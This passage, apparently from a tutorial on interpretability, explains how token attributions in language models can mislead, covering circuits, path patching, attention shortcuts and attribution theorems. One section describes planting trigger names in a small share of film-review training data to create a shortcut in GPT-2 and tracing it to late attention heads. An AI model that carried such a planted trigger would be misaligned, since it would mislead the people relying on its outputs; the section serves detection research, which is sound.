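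Words, like commas, can store sentiment from earlier in a prompt. Tigges and colleagues studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it. Conclusion: This movie is", and found that attention heads gathered the sentiment at the second "movie". If "horrible" and "hated" become "incredible" and "enjoyed", the same word at the same position pushes the model towards a positive ending. A highlight on "movie" is easier to misread than one on a comma, because a reader could plausibly suppose that harsh amateur reviewers write "movie" and kinder professional critics write "film".

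How such a token shows up in an attribution depends on the method. In the party stories, the relevant heads attended mainly to the comma, so a score based on attention would highlight it. A score based on token embeddings might highlight "hates" instead, because the comma's embedding is the same in both stories and the information about John's taste reaches it only in later layers. The two results would look contradictory, but "hates" is where the information came from and the comma is where a later head picked it up.

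More recent work has found that the state at a full stop can encode much more than sentiment. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from that state alone, taken from the middle layer or another layer of seven language models, including Gemma-3-27b and Qwen3-14b. They counted only word-for-word matches as correct. Reconstruction was perfect for simple sentences such as "The captain helped the baker" in every model and layer tested. Accuracy was typically above 85 percent for lists of nouns and above 50 percent for more complicated sentences.

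McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that even if a second network can extract the sentence, the language model may not do so. Chauhan and colleagues tested directly whether models use the states at particular tokens. They fine-tuned three models on small reasoning problems, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and set the states at chosen tokens to zero. In 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, zeroing the full stops and question marks ruined the answers, while zeroing everything else preserved the answers. The two results held together in one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and in none of Gemma's.

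Zeroing leaves the network with states unlike any it normally produces, which may cause some of the damage, but patching gave a similar ranking. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the full stop after a sentence like "Dave is nice" with the state from the end of "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that agreed with the patched-in sentence jumped from about 20 to about 60 percent at layer 4 and then fell back. Gemma's answers hardly changed.

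The Gemma models in the two studies differ in version and task, so the results don't conflict. They suggest that a model's representation of a full stop can contain information about the whole sentence even when the model depends little on it. Explaining a highlighted full stop as a summary therefore requires testing the model in question, because a result from GPT-2 or Pythia may not apply to it.

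Heavy attention to a punctuation mark is only weak evidence that the mark holds a summary, since punctuation can also be an attention sink. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages a head's attention from one type of token to another over a large body of text, and treats departures from that average as a sign of computation specific to the context. A comma that gets far more attention than the head usually gives to commas is a better candidate for a summary than one that gets the normal amount. But the comparison can miss summaries, because a head that reads from every comma would show no excess at any of them.

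### Ruling an answer out

A token can also favour an answer by making a rival answer less likely. The standard example comes from a task called *indirect object identification*, in which a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

Suppose a user explains the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" by replacing one word at a time with a neutral one. If "Peter" replaces the second "John", either Mary or John could receive the drink, so the difference should fall to near zero. The second "John" therefore gets credit for almost the whole preference for "Mary". From the wording, the user might infer that the model associates the two names, perhaps because Johns and Marys are often couples in its training data. "John" should then favour "Mary" in other sentences too, but *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*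 (2025) gives the example "Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to", where the right answer is "John".

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences with randomly chosen names. It gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, with an average difference of 3.56. A learned association between particular names could not produce that result. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model, probably because of different prompts or stricter scoring.)

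To find out what the model does instead, Wang and colleagues patched one connection between components at a time and worked backwards from the output. They identified 26 attention heads, whose main steps are as follows:

1. At the second "John", some heads attend back to the first "John" and record that the name has already appeared, and where.
2. At the final word, "to", other heads attend to the second "John" and collect this record. The paper calls them *S-inhibition heads*, with S for the subject of the sentence.
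3. Also at the final word, *name-mover heads* copy a name from earlier in the sentence. The record steers them away from "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that.

The second "John" thus rules out "John" as a candidate, leaving "Mary". Unlike the magazine's name, the second "John" carries information about the answer, but only about which candidate is wrong.

Wang and colleagues separated two signals in the record, one for the identity of the repeated name and one for the position of its first appearance, and found that position had the greater effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the main part of the signal as an instruction not to attend to the name in the first position, or the second. The word "and" can matter because it helps mark these positions. According to *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the position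 signal distinguishes a repeated name that stood before "and" from one that stood after it, and an experiment that changed only "and" to "alongside" showed that the signal depends on the word. "Alongside" conveys companionship just as well as "and" but evidently does not mark position in the same way, so a reader who saw "and" highlighted could mistakenly conclude that the model had registered Mary and John as companions.

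If repetition counts against a name, repeating "Mary" should lower the model's confidence in "Mary". Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift. For comparison, they used passages whose middle sentence was about John.

| Passage | Average logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 3.55 | 0.7% |
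| Extra mention of the wrong name ("John") | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the right name ("Mary") | 1.23 | 23.4% |

Neither an association between the names nor a simple preference for frequently mentioned names would predict these results. The comparison passages also rule out the extra sentence itself as the cause. Still, the model preferred the right name in more than three quarters of the difficult passages, so it does not rely on repetition alone. Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand these cases, in which the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary". Their analysis had not covered this behavior.

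On their own, the 26 heads reproduce 87 percent of the average logit difference, but the account has other gaps. When the researchers disabled the name-mover heads, other heads compensated, and the difference fell by only 5 percent. A deliberate search also found groups of heads whose removal affected the full model and the 26-head version very differently. The evidence for the function of the repeated name is strong because several kinds of intervention gave consistent results, though it comes from one simple task and a very small model from 2019.

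A highlight on "Europe" in "not in Europe" doesn't mean that the model favours a European answer. The word could be highlighted because it lowers the logits of European answers, or because it helps the model promote words that fit the whole phrase, which could include the names of other continents. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that the second process was more common, but it also found some evidence of the first. In more than 30 percent of examples, the tokens that attention pushed down most included words related to the negated term, such as "Europeans" and "european".

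### Signalling the class through attention

In all the cases so far, the highlighted token either carries or holds information. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) built classifiers in which the amount of attention the most highlighted tokens received carried the information, while the tokens themselves neither carried nor held it.

Many text classifiers have an attention layer that multiplies each word's embedding by a weight, followed by an encoder that turns the weighted words into a prediction. People read the weights as importance scores. But because the encoder receives the weighted words, it can learn from the weights as well as the words. In an extreme case, the attention layer could highlight the first word of every favourable review and the last word of every unfavourable one. The encoder could then classify a review by which end had the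 high weight, regardless of the words there. Bai and colleagues call this a *combinatorial shortcut*. It arises from how two parts of the network train together, not from an unsound cue in the data.

Their experiment used film reviews from IMDB. They added the same four default tokens, A, B, C and D, to every review, and allowed the attention layer to put weight only on these and on the first five tokens of the review. The layer could still read the whole review before setting the weights. Since the default tokens were the same in every review, a sound measure of importance would have scored them very low. The researchers tested two encoders, one that adds up the weighted embeddings (pooling) and one that takes word order into account (RCNN). The table gives the share of attention on each default token, averaged over ten training runs.

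| Encoder | Reviews | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
| Pooling | Negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| RCNN | Positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| RCNN | Negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |

Bai and colleagues summarise this as more than half of the attention going to default tokens. That is true of the average over the two classes, which is about 81 percent for pooling and 51 percent for RCNN, but not of positive reviews under RCNN. With pooling, most of the attention went to A for positive reviews, and nearly all of it was spread over B, C and D for negative ones. This difference is more informative than the totals because the encoder could infer a review's sentiment from it without using any of the review's words.

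The runs could have produced different codes, but they all used "A" for positive reviews. Bai and colleagues suggest that this is because the ready-made embedding of "A" lies slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while those of the other three letters lie slightly closer to "bad". The default tokens were therefore not perfectly neutral. But a slight resemblance to "good" could hardly make "A" the most informative token in a film review. It more likely only determined which letter stood for which class.

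The letter "A" is highlighted in positive reviews, but it also appears in every negative review, with about a thousandth of the attention, and the model still classifies those reviews as negative. The model therefore does not treat the letter as a sign of a good film, although someone who looked only at a few positive reviews might conclude that it does.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) describes the same problem in explanation methods that train one network to select a few features and another to predict the answer from them. If each input has one certain label and there are at least as many features as classes, selecting a single feature is enough to encode the answer. With two classes, the first network can select the first token for one class and the second token for the other. Designers penalise long explanations to make them easier to read, but the penalty makes this code the preferred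 solution. The film-review system whose decisions Jacovi and Goldberg could partly predict from punctuation counts and text length also selects words before classifying, so it could have learned such a code.

Methods that don't train a selector can have a related problem. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) applied common attribution methods to small logical tasks and masked the inputs that scored below a threshold. In the simpler tasks, the pattern of masking among irrelevant inputs rarely revealed the class when the scores came from integrated gradients or KernelSHAP. In the most complicated tasks, it consistently did. An irrelevant token's score can therefore vary with the answer, which makes the token look informative to anyone comparing highlights across examples.

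Bai and colleagues propose two remedies for classifiers that are still in training. The first trains the encoder with random attention weights, so the weights have no connection with the class and the encoder has no code to learn. It then freezes the encoder and trains only the attention layer, which has to highlight words the encoder can use. The second gives some training examples more influence than others, to make the weights less predictive of the class. Both methods improved the explanations in their tests.

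Neither method helps with a language model that is already trained, and it is unclear how much of this applies to such a model. The classifiers had a single attention layer, and the published attention shares describe the reviews they had trained on. A large language model has hundreds of attention heads, and nobody restricts them to nine tokens. But chat prompts contain tokens that never change, such as the markers around each turn. These formatting tokens received 36 percent of the credit in Nguyen's experiment with OLMoE, and some of that credit could reflect a code of this kind.

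Patching would distinguish a code carried by attention weights from a summary stored in a token's state. Copying the state of a comma that stores sentiment should change the answer, whereas copying the embedding of "A" from a positive review into a negative one would change nothing, because the two embeddings are identical. An experimenter would have to copy the attention weights from the positive review, which should make the model classify the negative review as positive.

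## Tracing what the model does with the token

Tracing a highlighted token means intervening on one model component at a time to find the route by which the token affects the answer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens give a good example in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, because they planted the cue themselves and knew how strongly it affected the model before tracing it.

### Actors' names in film reviews

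The researchers cut film reviews to two sentences each and used name-recognition software to find the actors. In 72 of the 24,862 training reviews, they replaced the actor's name with one of two planted names, using one only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. One pair, chosen arbitrarily, was Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler. The paper gives the share of planted reviews as both 0.3 and 0.03 percent, but the count fits 0.3. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 to answer "A" for a negative review or "B" for a positive one.

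About 10,000 test reviews each appeared with the original name, the positive name and the negative name. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four fine-tuned copies of the model with different pairs of actors.

| Review | Original name | Name agrees with the review | Name contradicts the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1 | 96.8 | 54.3 |
| Negative | 69.9 | 87.4 | 33.4 |

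A contradicting name lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points on average. The strength of the shortcut varied between copies. In negative reviews, the positive name lowered accuracy by 24 to 51 points, depending on the pair of actors. When the planted share was 1 percent, the copies misclassified 93 to 99 percent of the negative reviews that contained the positive name.

A name that agreed with the review made the model more accurate. The shortcut would therefore look like an improvement to a developer whose test data had the same link between names and ratings as the training data.

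### Path patching in practice

When an experimenter patches an internal state, the copied state affects everything that later draws on it. *Path patching* restricts the copy to one route, such as the direct route from an attention head to the output. It requires a second version of each text that differs only in the cue. Eshuijs and colleagues used positive reviews with the negative name, and made the second version by substituting a neutral name, drawn at random from common first and last names. The neutral name had the same gender and the same number of tokens, so every later word kept its position. For each of 200 reviews, they did the following:

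1. Run the review with the negative name and record the logit difference between the two labels.
2. Run it with the neutral name and store what each component produces.
3. Run the first version again, but replace one component's output with the stored one, only on its direct route to the model's output. The change in the logit difference is the part of the name's effect that this component contributes directly.

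Three attention heads stood out, all in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers. The strongest attended more to the planted name than to neutral names, and its output also shifted the logit difference further. The researchers call the three heads *label heads*.

They then repeated the procedure one step further back, restricting each copy to its route through the label heads. This time the largest effects came from MLPs, which transform the state at each position without drawing on other positions. The MLP in the first layer mattered most. Early MLPs probably add information to the state at the name, and late heads carry it to the final position, where it counts towards a label.

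To measure how much of the effect takes this route, the researchers reversed the experiment. They gave the model the neutral name and copied in only the route's activations from the run with the negative name. In positive reviews, the negative name lowered accuracy by 19.5 points and the copied route lowered it by 11.0, which the paper reports as 57 percent of the effect. In negative reviews, the name raised accuracy by 16.6 points and the route raised it by 11.4, or 69 percent. The remaining 31 to 43 percent must reach the output by other routes. These figures compare average accuracy, so they don't establish that the route misled the model on the same reviews as the name did.

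Switching off the label heads cut the average drop from 30 points to 6. (The 30 comes from one fine-tuned copy, while the 33 above is the average of four.) Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the intervention did little damage. The remaining drop was only 0.8 points for a contradicting negative name, but still 11.3 points for a contradicting positive name.

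The important heads differed between the fine-tuned copies, but they were always in the last few layers. When the researchers planted fewer names, more components contributed, and the most important head no longer clearly distinguished planted names from neutral ones. A weak full-stop shortcut might be just as hard to trace, because its effect could be spread over many components.

The paper's conclusion that the model decides on a label before it has processed the whole review needs some qualification. The state at the name can't reflect later words, so the information there is premature. But the label heads write to the final position, after the whole review, and the model can still combine their contribution with other evidence. It answered correctly on more than half of the positive reviews with the negative name.

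Late attention can also favour a wrong answer in newer models. *How Language Models Process Negation* tested six of them on prompts such as "An animal that cannot fly is a", which the models sometimes complete with "bird". The researchers restricted every attention head after a chosen layer to the first token and the current one. Accuracy on the negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 percent for Llama-3.1, and rose for the other five models too. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best layer for each model. The intervention disabled late attention as a whole, so it locates the problem less precisely than path patching does.

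### From the heads back to the tokens

Eshuijs and colleagues turned their finding into an attribution method, *Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA). The score of token *i* is

HTAᵢ = Σ *a*ᵢ · LD(*x*ᵢ*W*)

The sum runs over the heads whose output shifts the logit difference by more than a set threshold. For each of these heads, *a*ᵢ is the attention weight from the final position to token *i*, and *x*ᵢ is the state at that token just before the head's layer. The matrix *W* maps this state to what the head would output if its attention weight on the token were 1. LD converts the result into a direct effect on the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B".

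Suppose an attention head gives the name a weight of 0.6, and the name's state would add 2.0 to the logit difference at a weight of 1. The name then scores 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2. An attention sink scores low even with a large weight, because its state would add little to the logit difference.

The researchers compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews, each with the negative name and with a neutral one. A good method should score the planted name higher than the neutral name. HTA and LIME separated the two about equally well by AUROC, and both did better than integrated gradients. HTA did best on *Cohen's d*, the distance between the two average scores divided by their typical spread:

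*d* = (μ₁ − μ₂) / σ

AUROC can't rise any further once the two sets of scores no longer overlap, but *d* keeps growing as the gap widens. A wide gap helps a user who has only a few examples for choosing a cutoff. HTA also needs only one forward pass, while LIME runs the model on at least 1,000 altered texts.

This was a favourable test for HTA, however, because the researchers had designed it around the mechanism they found in these models. They also compared the size of the scores and ignored the sign, so the results don't show whether any method identified the label that the name favoured.

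### A highlighted "10" and a highlighted full stop

HTA reads the states in late layers, which may contain information from many earlier words. Its scores therefore belong to positions more than to the words that stand there. One negative review ended with "Rating: 4/10", and HTA gave its top score to "10", ahead of "4". Eshuijs and colleagues explain that the model can tell that the rating is low only once it has read both numbers. A reader who saw "10" highlighted might instead conclude that the model associates tens with bad films, or that it had misread the score. (LIME's top token in the same review was "vampire", and that of integrated gradients was "annoy".)

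The researchers warn that a full stop could mislead in the same way if it gets the highest score only because the model has stored its prediction there.

A second round of path patching, like the one that led from the label heads to the early MLPs, could show whether the full stop in the review about the dragging plot stores a verdict or acts as a shortcut. The experimenter would first replace the full stop with another mark and keep the words. If the full stop is a shortcut, this should change what the label heads receive, probably through the early MLPs at that position. The experimenter would then restore the full stop and replace the complaints with praise of the same token length. If the full stop stores a verdict, its state should change, and patching should identify attention heads that bring the information there from "drags" and "none of the jokes land".

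### Failures on real benchmarks

Planted names have an obvious neutral substitute, but most real failures don't. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to explain ordinary benchmark failures without patching. They used small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, coding and long agent tasks, whose inputs averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

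To select failures, the researchers had four language models each propose the first token at which the answer went wrong. Human annotators checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would put the model back on a correct course. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the replacement's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as probable. Between 17 and 41 percent of the failures on each benchmark met these criteria, and most of the rejected instruction-following and agent failures had no suitable replacement token. The results therefore describe failures that changing a single token could fix, and largely exclude errors that build up over several steps.

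For each selected failure, the researchers attributed the logit difference between the wrong token and the alternative. They used a form of *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes credit from the output back through the layers to the input tokens. Positive credit favours the wrong token and negative credit favours the alternative.

Where the highlights were unclear, they built an *attribution graph*. Each node is the state at one layer and one token position, and each edge estimates how much of a later state's credit comes from an earlier one. For an earlier state *h*ᵢ and a later state *h*ⱼ, the edge is

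*E*ᵢⱼ = *h*ᵢ · ∇ᵢ(*h*ⱼ · *g*ⱼ)

Here *g*ⱼ is the gradient of the logit difference at the later state, which the method treats as fixed. This is gradient times input again, with modified gradient rules and an internal state in place of the output. The researchers then removed the weakest edges, because a complete graph would be unreadable.

In most cases from the instruction-following, coding and agent benchmarks, the annotators saw a pattern in the input highlights alone. An appendix reports no visible pattern in 23 of 57 failures from the instruction-following, coding and mathematics benchmarks. The selection rates imply about 145 failures for these three benchmarks, so the 57 are probably a subset. The graph helped with some of the failures that had no visible pattern, but a large share of the mathematics failures remained unexplained.

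The most common pattern was too little credit on a relevant token. When a user asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, the smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" followed by a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction received no negative credit in this model but clearly negative credit in a larger one. A coding example showed the opposite fault, too much credit on an irrelevant token. The model began a range with "(a" where it should have written "(min", and the highlights fell on the "(a" in the function's first line.

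Explaining one failure required a graph. The prompt asked the model to repeat a request and then answer it. After repeating the request, the model should have continued with a name in double angle brackets, but it wrote "First". The highlights showed strong credit for both options. In the graph, the brackets briefly overtook "First" at layer 16, but "First" had larger contributions in later layers and ended up ahead.

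This describes the contest layer by layer but doesn't explain why "First" was a candidate. In the prompt, "First" is the next word after the request, so the model may have just kept copying the prompt. The graph is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it.

Neither method explained why the model, after writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is approximately "1.4", added a "0" instead of a "1". Tan and colleagues suspect that their graphs are too coarse for such errors because the graphs combine all the numbers in a state into one score. In another mathematics example, most of the credit went to the marker at the start of the text. The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias of the model, but start markers are typical attention sinks, so the credit could also come partly from the method.

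### Were the patterns confirmed?

Two annotators judged whether the highlights or the graph explained a failure. Before they discussed their criteria, they agreed in 47 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards they agreed on 88 percent of the coding failures. Better agreement makes the categories more consistent, but annotators can agree on an explanation that is plausible and wrong.

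Tan and colleagues tested the highlights by intervention. In 60 failures, they masked the highest-scoring input tokens one after another until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This always worked and took 1.7 tokens on average. When they ranked tokens by a plain gradient instead, it worked in 96.7 percent of cases and took 3.7 tokens. The highlighted tokens evidently affect the output, although the researchers counted any change of answer as a success and did not compare the results with masking randomly chosen tokens.

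The masking test doesn't confirm the named patterns, however. If the model gave "commas" too little weight, masking the word should change little, and drawing more attention to it should help. But the paper reports that its method gave high importance to the words of the no-commas rule in this example. The model may have used "commas" in the wrong direction, so that mentioning commas made a comma more likely, much as "fly" makes "bird" more likely even when it follows "cannot". In that case, masking the word should make the comma less likely.

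The paths in the graphs need separate tests, because an intervention on the input doesn't show which path the effect took. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generation model, tested a graph by disabling its 30 most influential internal features in the original model and comparing the measured changes in the other features with the graph's predictions. The researchers ran this test because a graph can be internally consistent and still predict the model's behavior incorrectly.

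Comparisons between models provide only indirect support. Tan and colleagues found that the total credit was more negative in larger models that corrected a small model's errors, and took this as evidence of genuine improvement. But the credit adds up to roughly the logit difference, so the total has to fall when the model starts to prefer the right token. Only a change in how the credit is distributed, such as a shift towards the instruction, gives information beyond the fact that the answer improved.

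### Circuits that get right what the model gets wrong

Even an account based on many interventions can fail on the cases an investigator most wants to explain. A *circuit* is a set of components and connections proposed as the mechanism for a task. To test it, researchers keep the circuit running and replace everything else, for instance with average activations. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested circuits in GPT-2 small for the task of naming the recipient of a gift. They measured how often each circuit chose the same name as the full model, separately for prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. The table gives the results as percentages.

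| Circuit | Agreement when GPT-2 is right | Agreement when GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found by hand (26 heads) | 99.5 | 15.2 |
| ACDC (automated) | 97.3 | 11.8 |
| Edge Pruning (automated) | 98.3 | 11.4 |
| EAP-IG (automated) | 99.1 | 41.7 |

The circuit found by hand agrees with GPT-2 on nearly 99 percent of all prompts, but GPT-2 made only 884 errors on 100,000 prompts, so an overall figure would hide a circuit's failure to reproduce those errors. With two names to choose from, a circuit that always gave the right answer would score 100 percent in the first column and 0 in the second. Three of the four circuits are close to that, which means they match the correct answers better than they match GPT-2's answers.

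The circuits may match the model's errors less often than its correct answers because the errors are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close. The gap shrank in several other tasks, but it remained for every circuit in the table. It is not universal, since one automated circuit matched 69 percent of a different model's errors and 66 percent of its correct answers in a task about completing Python documentation.

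The researchers then added 63 combinations of omitted attention head and position to the circuit found by hand. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 percent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 points. Random additions of the same kind typically raised agreement on errors to 29 percent.

Some of the restored heads take information from the word for the object being given, such as "bone". When the researchers replaced that information with information from "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original account explains the answer through the repeated name and gives the object no role. Someone relying on it would probably dismiss a highlight on "bone" as an artifact, even though the object helps determine the answer in some errors.

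The same risk applies to the label heads in the film-review models. The route through them reproduces much of the average effect of a planted name, but an investigator who wants to explain one misclassified review should check that it also reproduces the error in that review.

### Labels for heads and features

Tracing also relies on descriptions of what each component does, and these can be as misleading as the wording of a token. *APP* (2025) describes *previous-token heads* in GPT-2 small as heads that always attend to the token just before the current one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had given the same label. In 150 examples of general text, the previous token received the head's highest attention in only 42 percent of cases. This is a clear tendency, but anyone who used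 the label to predict which token would receive the most attention in new text of this kind would be wrong more often than right. The label may fit better on the prompts for which the earlier researchers chose it.

Automating the work doesn't remove this problem. Haklay and colleagues built a system in which Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from 2025, designed experiments and described the function of each component. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, but the model could also list the heads of the gift-recipient circuit and their functions from memory. So for a published circuit, a match is weak evidence that the experiments support the description.

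Units smaller than heads have similar problems. Researchers can break a layer's computation into thousands of *features*, and they usually name a feature after the tokens on which it is most active. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) traced what activates such features in Gemma-2-2B and how they affect the output. One feature was active on words so varied that they suggested no common theme on their own. The tokens that contributed to it through attention showed that it responds to things the text has already mentioned or has marked with words like "the", "this" or "latter".

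Another feature mainly made the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". It was active on "on" and on certain verbs, so a reader who named it after the highlighted tokens might have thought it represents a preposition or a place, and would have missed its effect on the model's output.

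## Stating the explanation as a prediction about other inputs

Suppose deleting "drags" from the film review lowers the logit difference ("negative" minus "positive") by 1.2. A reader will probably summarize this as "the model treats 'drags' as negative". That summary covers every text containing the word, including "The plot never drags", but the score measures the effect of one deletion from one review.

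*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) compares this step to judging a classifier by a single correct answer. Random guessing between two labels is right half the time, so one correct answer shows very little. People therefore measure a classifier's accuracy on a large test set, but they rarely hold explanations to the same standard. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists overstatements from published papers, such as the claim that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. No standard attribution method supports that claim without strong extra assumptions.

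To test the summary about "drags", the reader has to restate it as a prediction. One possible prediction is that the attribution method will score "drags" in favour of "negative" in other reviews, which the reader can check by computing more attributions. Another is that adding "drags" to other reviews will make the model's answers more negative, which the reader can check by running the model on the edited reviews.

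### Different models with the same score

For some popular methods, a score may not even settle how the model responds to small changes in the same input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods that have two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline inputs *X*:

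Σ φⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[ *f*(*X*) ]

*Linearity* concerns models that compute a separate function of each feature and add the results, so that *f*(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ). A method is linear if it gives feature *j* the same score in such a model as it would if *f*ⱼ were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with independent removal have both properties.

The theorem is about a user who sees only the scores and must decide between two possible behaviours, for example whether the output changes or stays flat when one feature moves slightly. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the user detects a change when there is one, and *specificity* is the probability that the user reports no change when there is none. Both are worst cases over all the models that the user considers possible. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, however the user interprets the scores,

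specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and randomly reports a change 30 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Guessing this way already reaches the limit, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results.

A model with one feature, whose value is 5 and whose baseline is 0, shows why. Completeness requires the feature's score to be *f*(5) − *f*(0). Each row of the table describes an invented model whose output is linear between the listed points.

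| Behaviour near 5 | *f*(0) | *f*(4) | *f*(5) | *f*(6) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Flat | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Falling | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Rising | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

The first three models have the same score despite behaving differently near 5, while the first and last have different scores despite behaving identically there. The score depends on what the model does at the baseline, so reshaping the model far from 5 can produce any score. The proof for many features adds up one-feature functions of this kind, and linearity ensures that each feature keeps the score it had alone. The proof requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and a class of models rich enough to contain these bent lines, as ordinary neural networks are.

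A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit.

Because trained networks may not resemble models designed to defeat the user, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the attribution scores to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

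None of these experiments used text, and the proof assumes features that vary continuously, although the researchers expect it to extend to discrete features with more than a few possible values. If a user compares a word only with its absence, the feature has two values. In a model with a single token, the score would then equal the effect of removing that token and leave no ambiguity. The theorem applies more naturally to replacing "drags" with other words. When a token is only present or absent, the ambiguity comes from the other tokens. For example, a Shapley value of 0.5 fits both a model that gives one point if at least one of two tokens is present and a model that adds half a point for each.

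### What would make a score informative

The theorem leaves several ways out. All of these methods describe linear models correctly, and a gradient correctly describes the response to a sufficiently small change. The user can also query the model more often. Suppose the output can change by at most *L* for each unit change in a feature, and the user wants to know whether it changes by ε anywhere within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that *n* randomly chosen evaluations can achieve perfect specificity and

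sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / *L*δ)ⁿ

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92 percent. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten features together take roughly 20,000 for similar reliability. A language model has no such known limit on how fast its output changes with the wording, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it, but we can still run the model on changed inputs.

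Another option is to know more about the model in advance. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider all the models that a user thinks possible and that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what those models could predict on other inputs. Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree has limited depth. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative for functions that are neither steep nor sharply curved. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations. The paper deals with tabular data, and its positive result for shallow trees does not cover large language models.

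The provider of an explanation could supply the missing information. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that savings of 100 Deutschmarks would have changed the decision. Their card adds that this also holds for higher savings as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that changing jobs could invalidate the explanation. A similar card for "drags" might limit the explanation to short film reviews without negation. But establishing those limits for a language model would first require examining many texts.

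### A rule with a measurable error rate

The framework that Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah propose, ExSum (short for "explanation summary"), turns an impression from a few highlights into a rule about scores. Each rule has an *applicability function*, which picks out the tokens it covers, and a *behaviour function*, which gives the range in which their scores should fall. Three metrics describe its quality:

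- *Coverage* is the share of all tokens to which the rule applies.
- *Validity* is the share of those tokens whose scores fall in the predicted range.
- *Sharpness* is 1 minus the probability that the score of a randomly chosen token would fall in the range.

Sharpness is necessary because a rule that allows every possible score would always be valid.

Their main example is the language model RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned to classify short film-review sentences. In one positive sentence, SHAP gives "memorable" the highest score, 0.479, and "for" a score of −0.02. A reader might conclude that strongly positive words contribute a lot and that function words hardly matter. The researchers used the dataset's sentiment ratings to turn the first conclusion into a rule that any word rated more positive than "memorable" should score between 0.479 and 1.

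The rule covers 1.6 percent of words and has a sharpness of 99.8 percent, but its validity is only 3.1 percent, so it is wrong for nearly every word it covers. Part of the reason is probably that the reader notices "memorable" because its score is unusually high, so most similar words will score lower. Widening the range to between −0.01 and 1 raises validity to 90.4 percent but lowers sharpness to 28.6 percent, because about 71 percent of all words have scores in that range. Knowing that a word is strongly positive raises the chance of a correct prediction only from about 71 to 90 percent.

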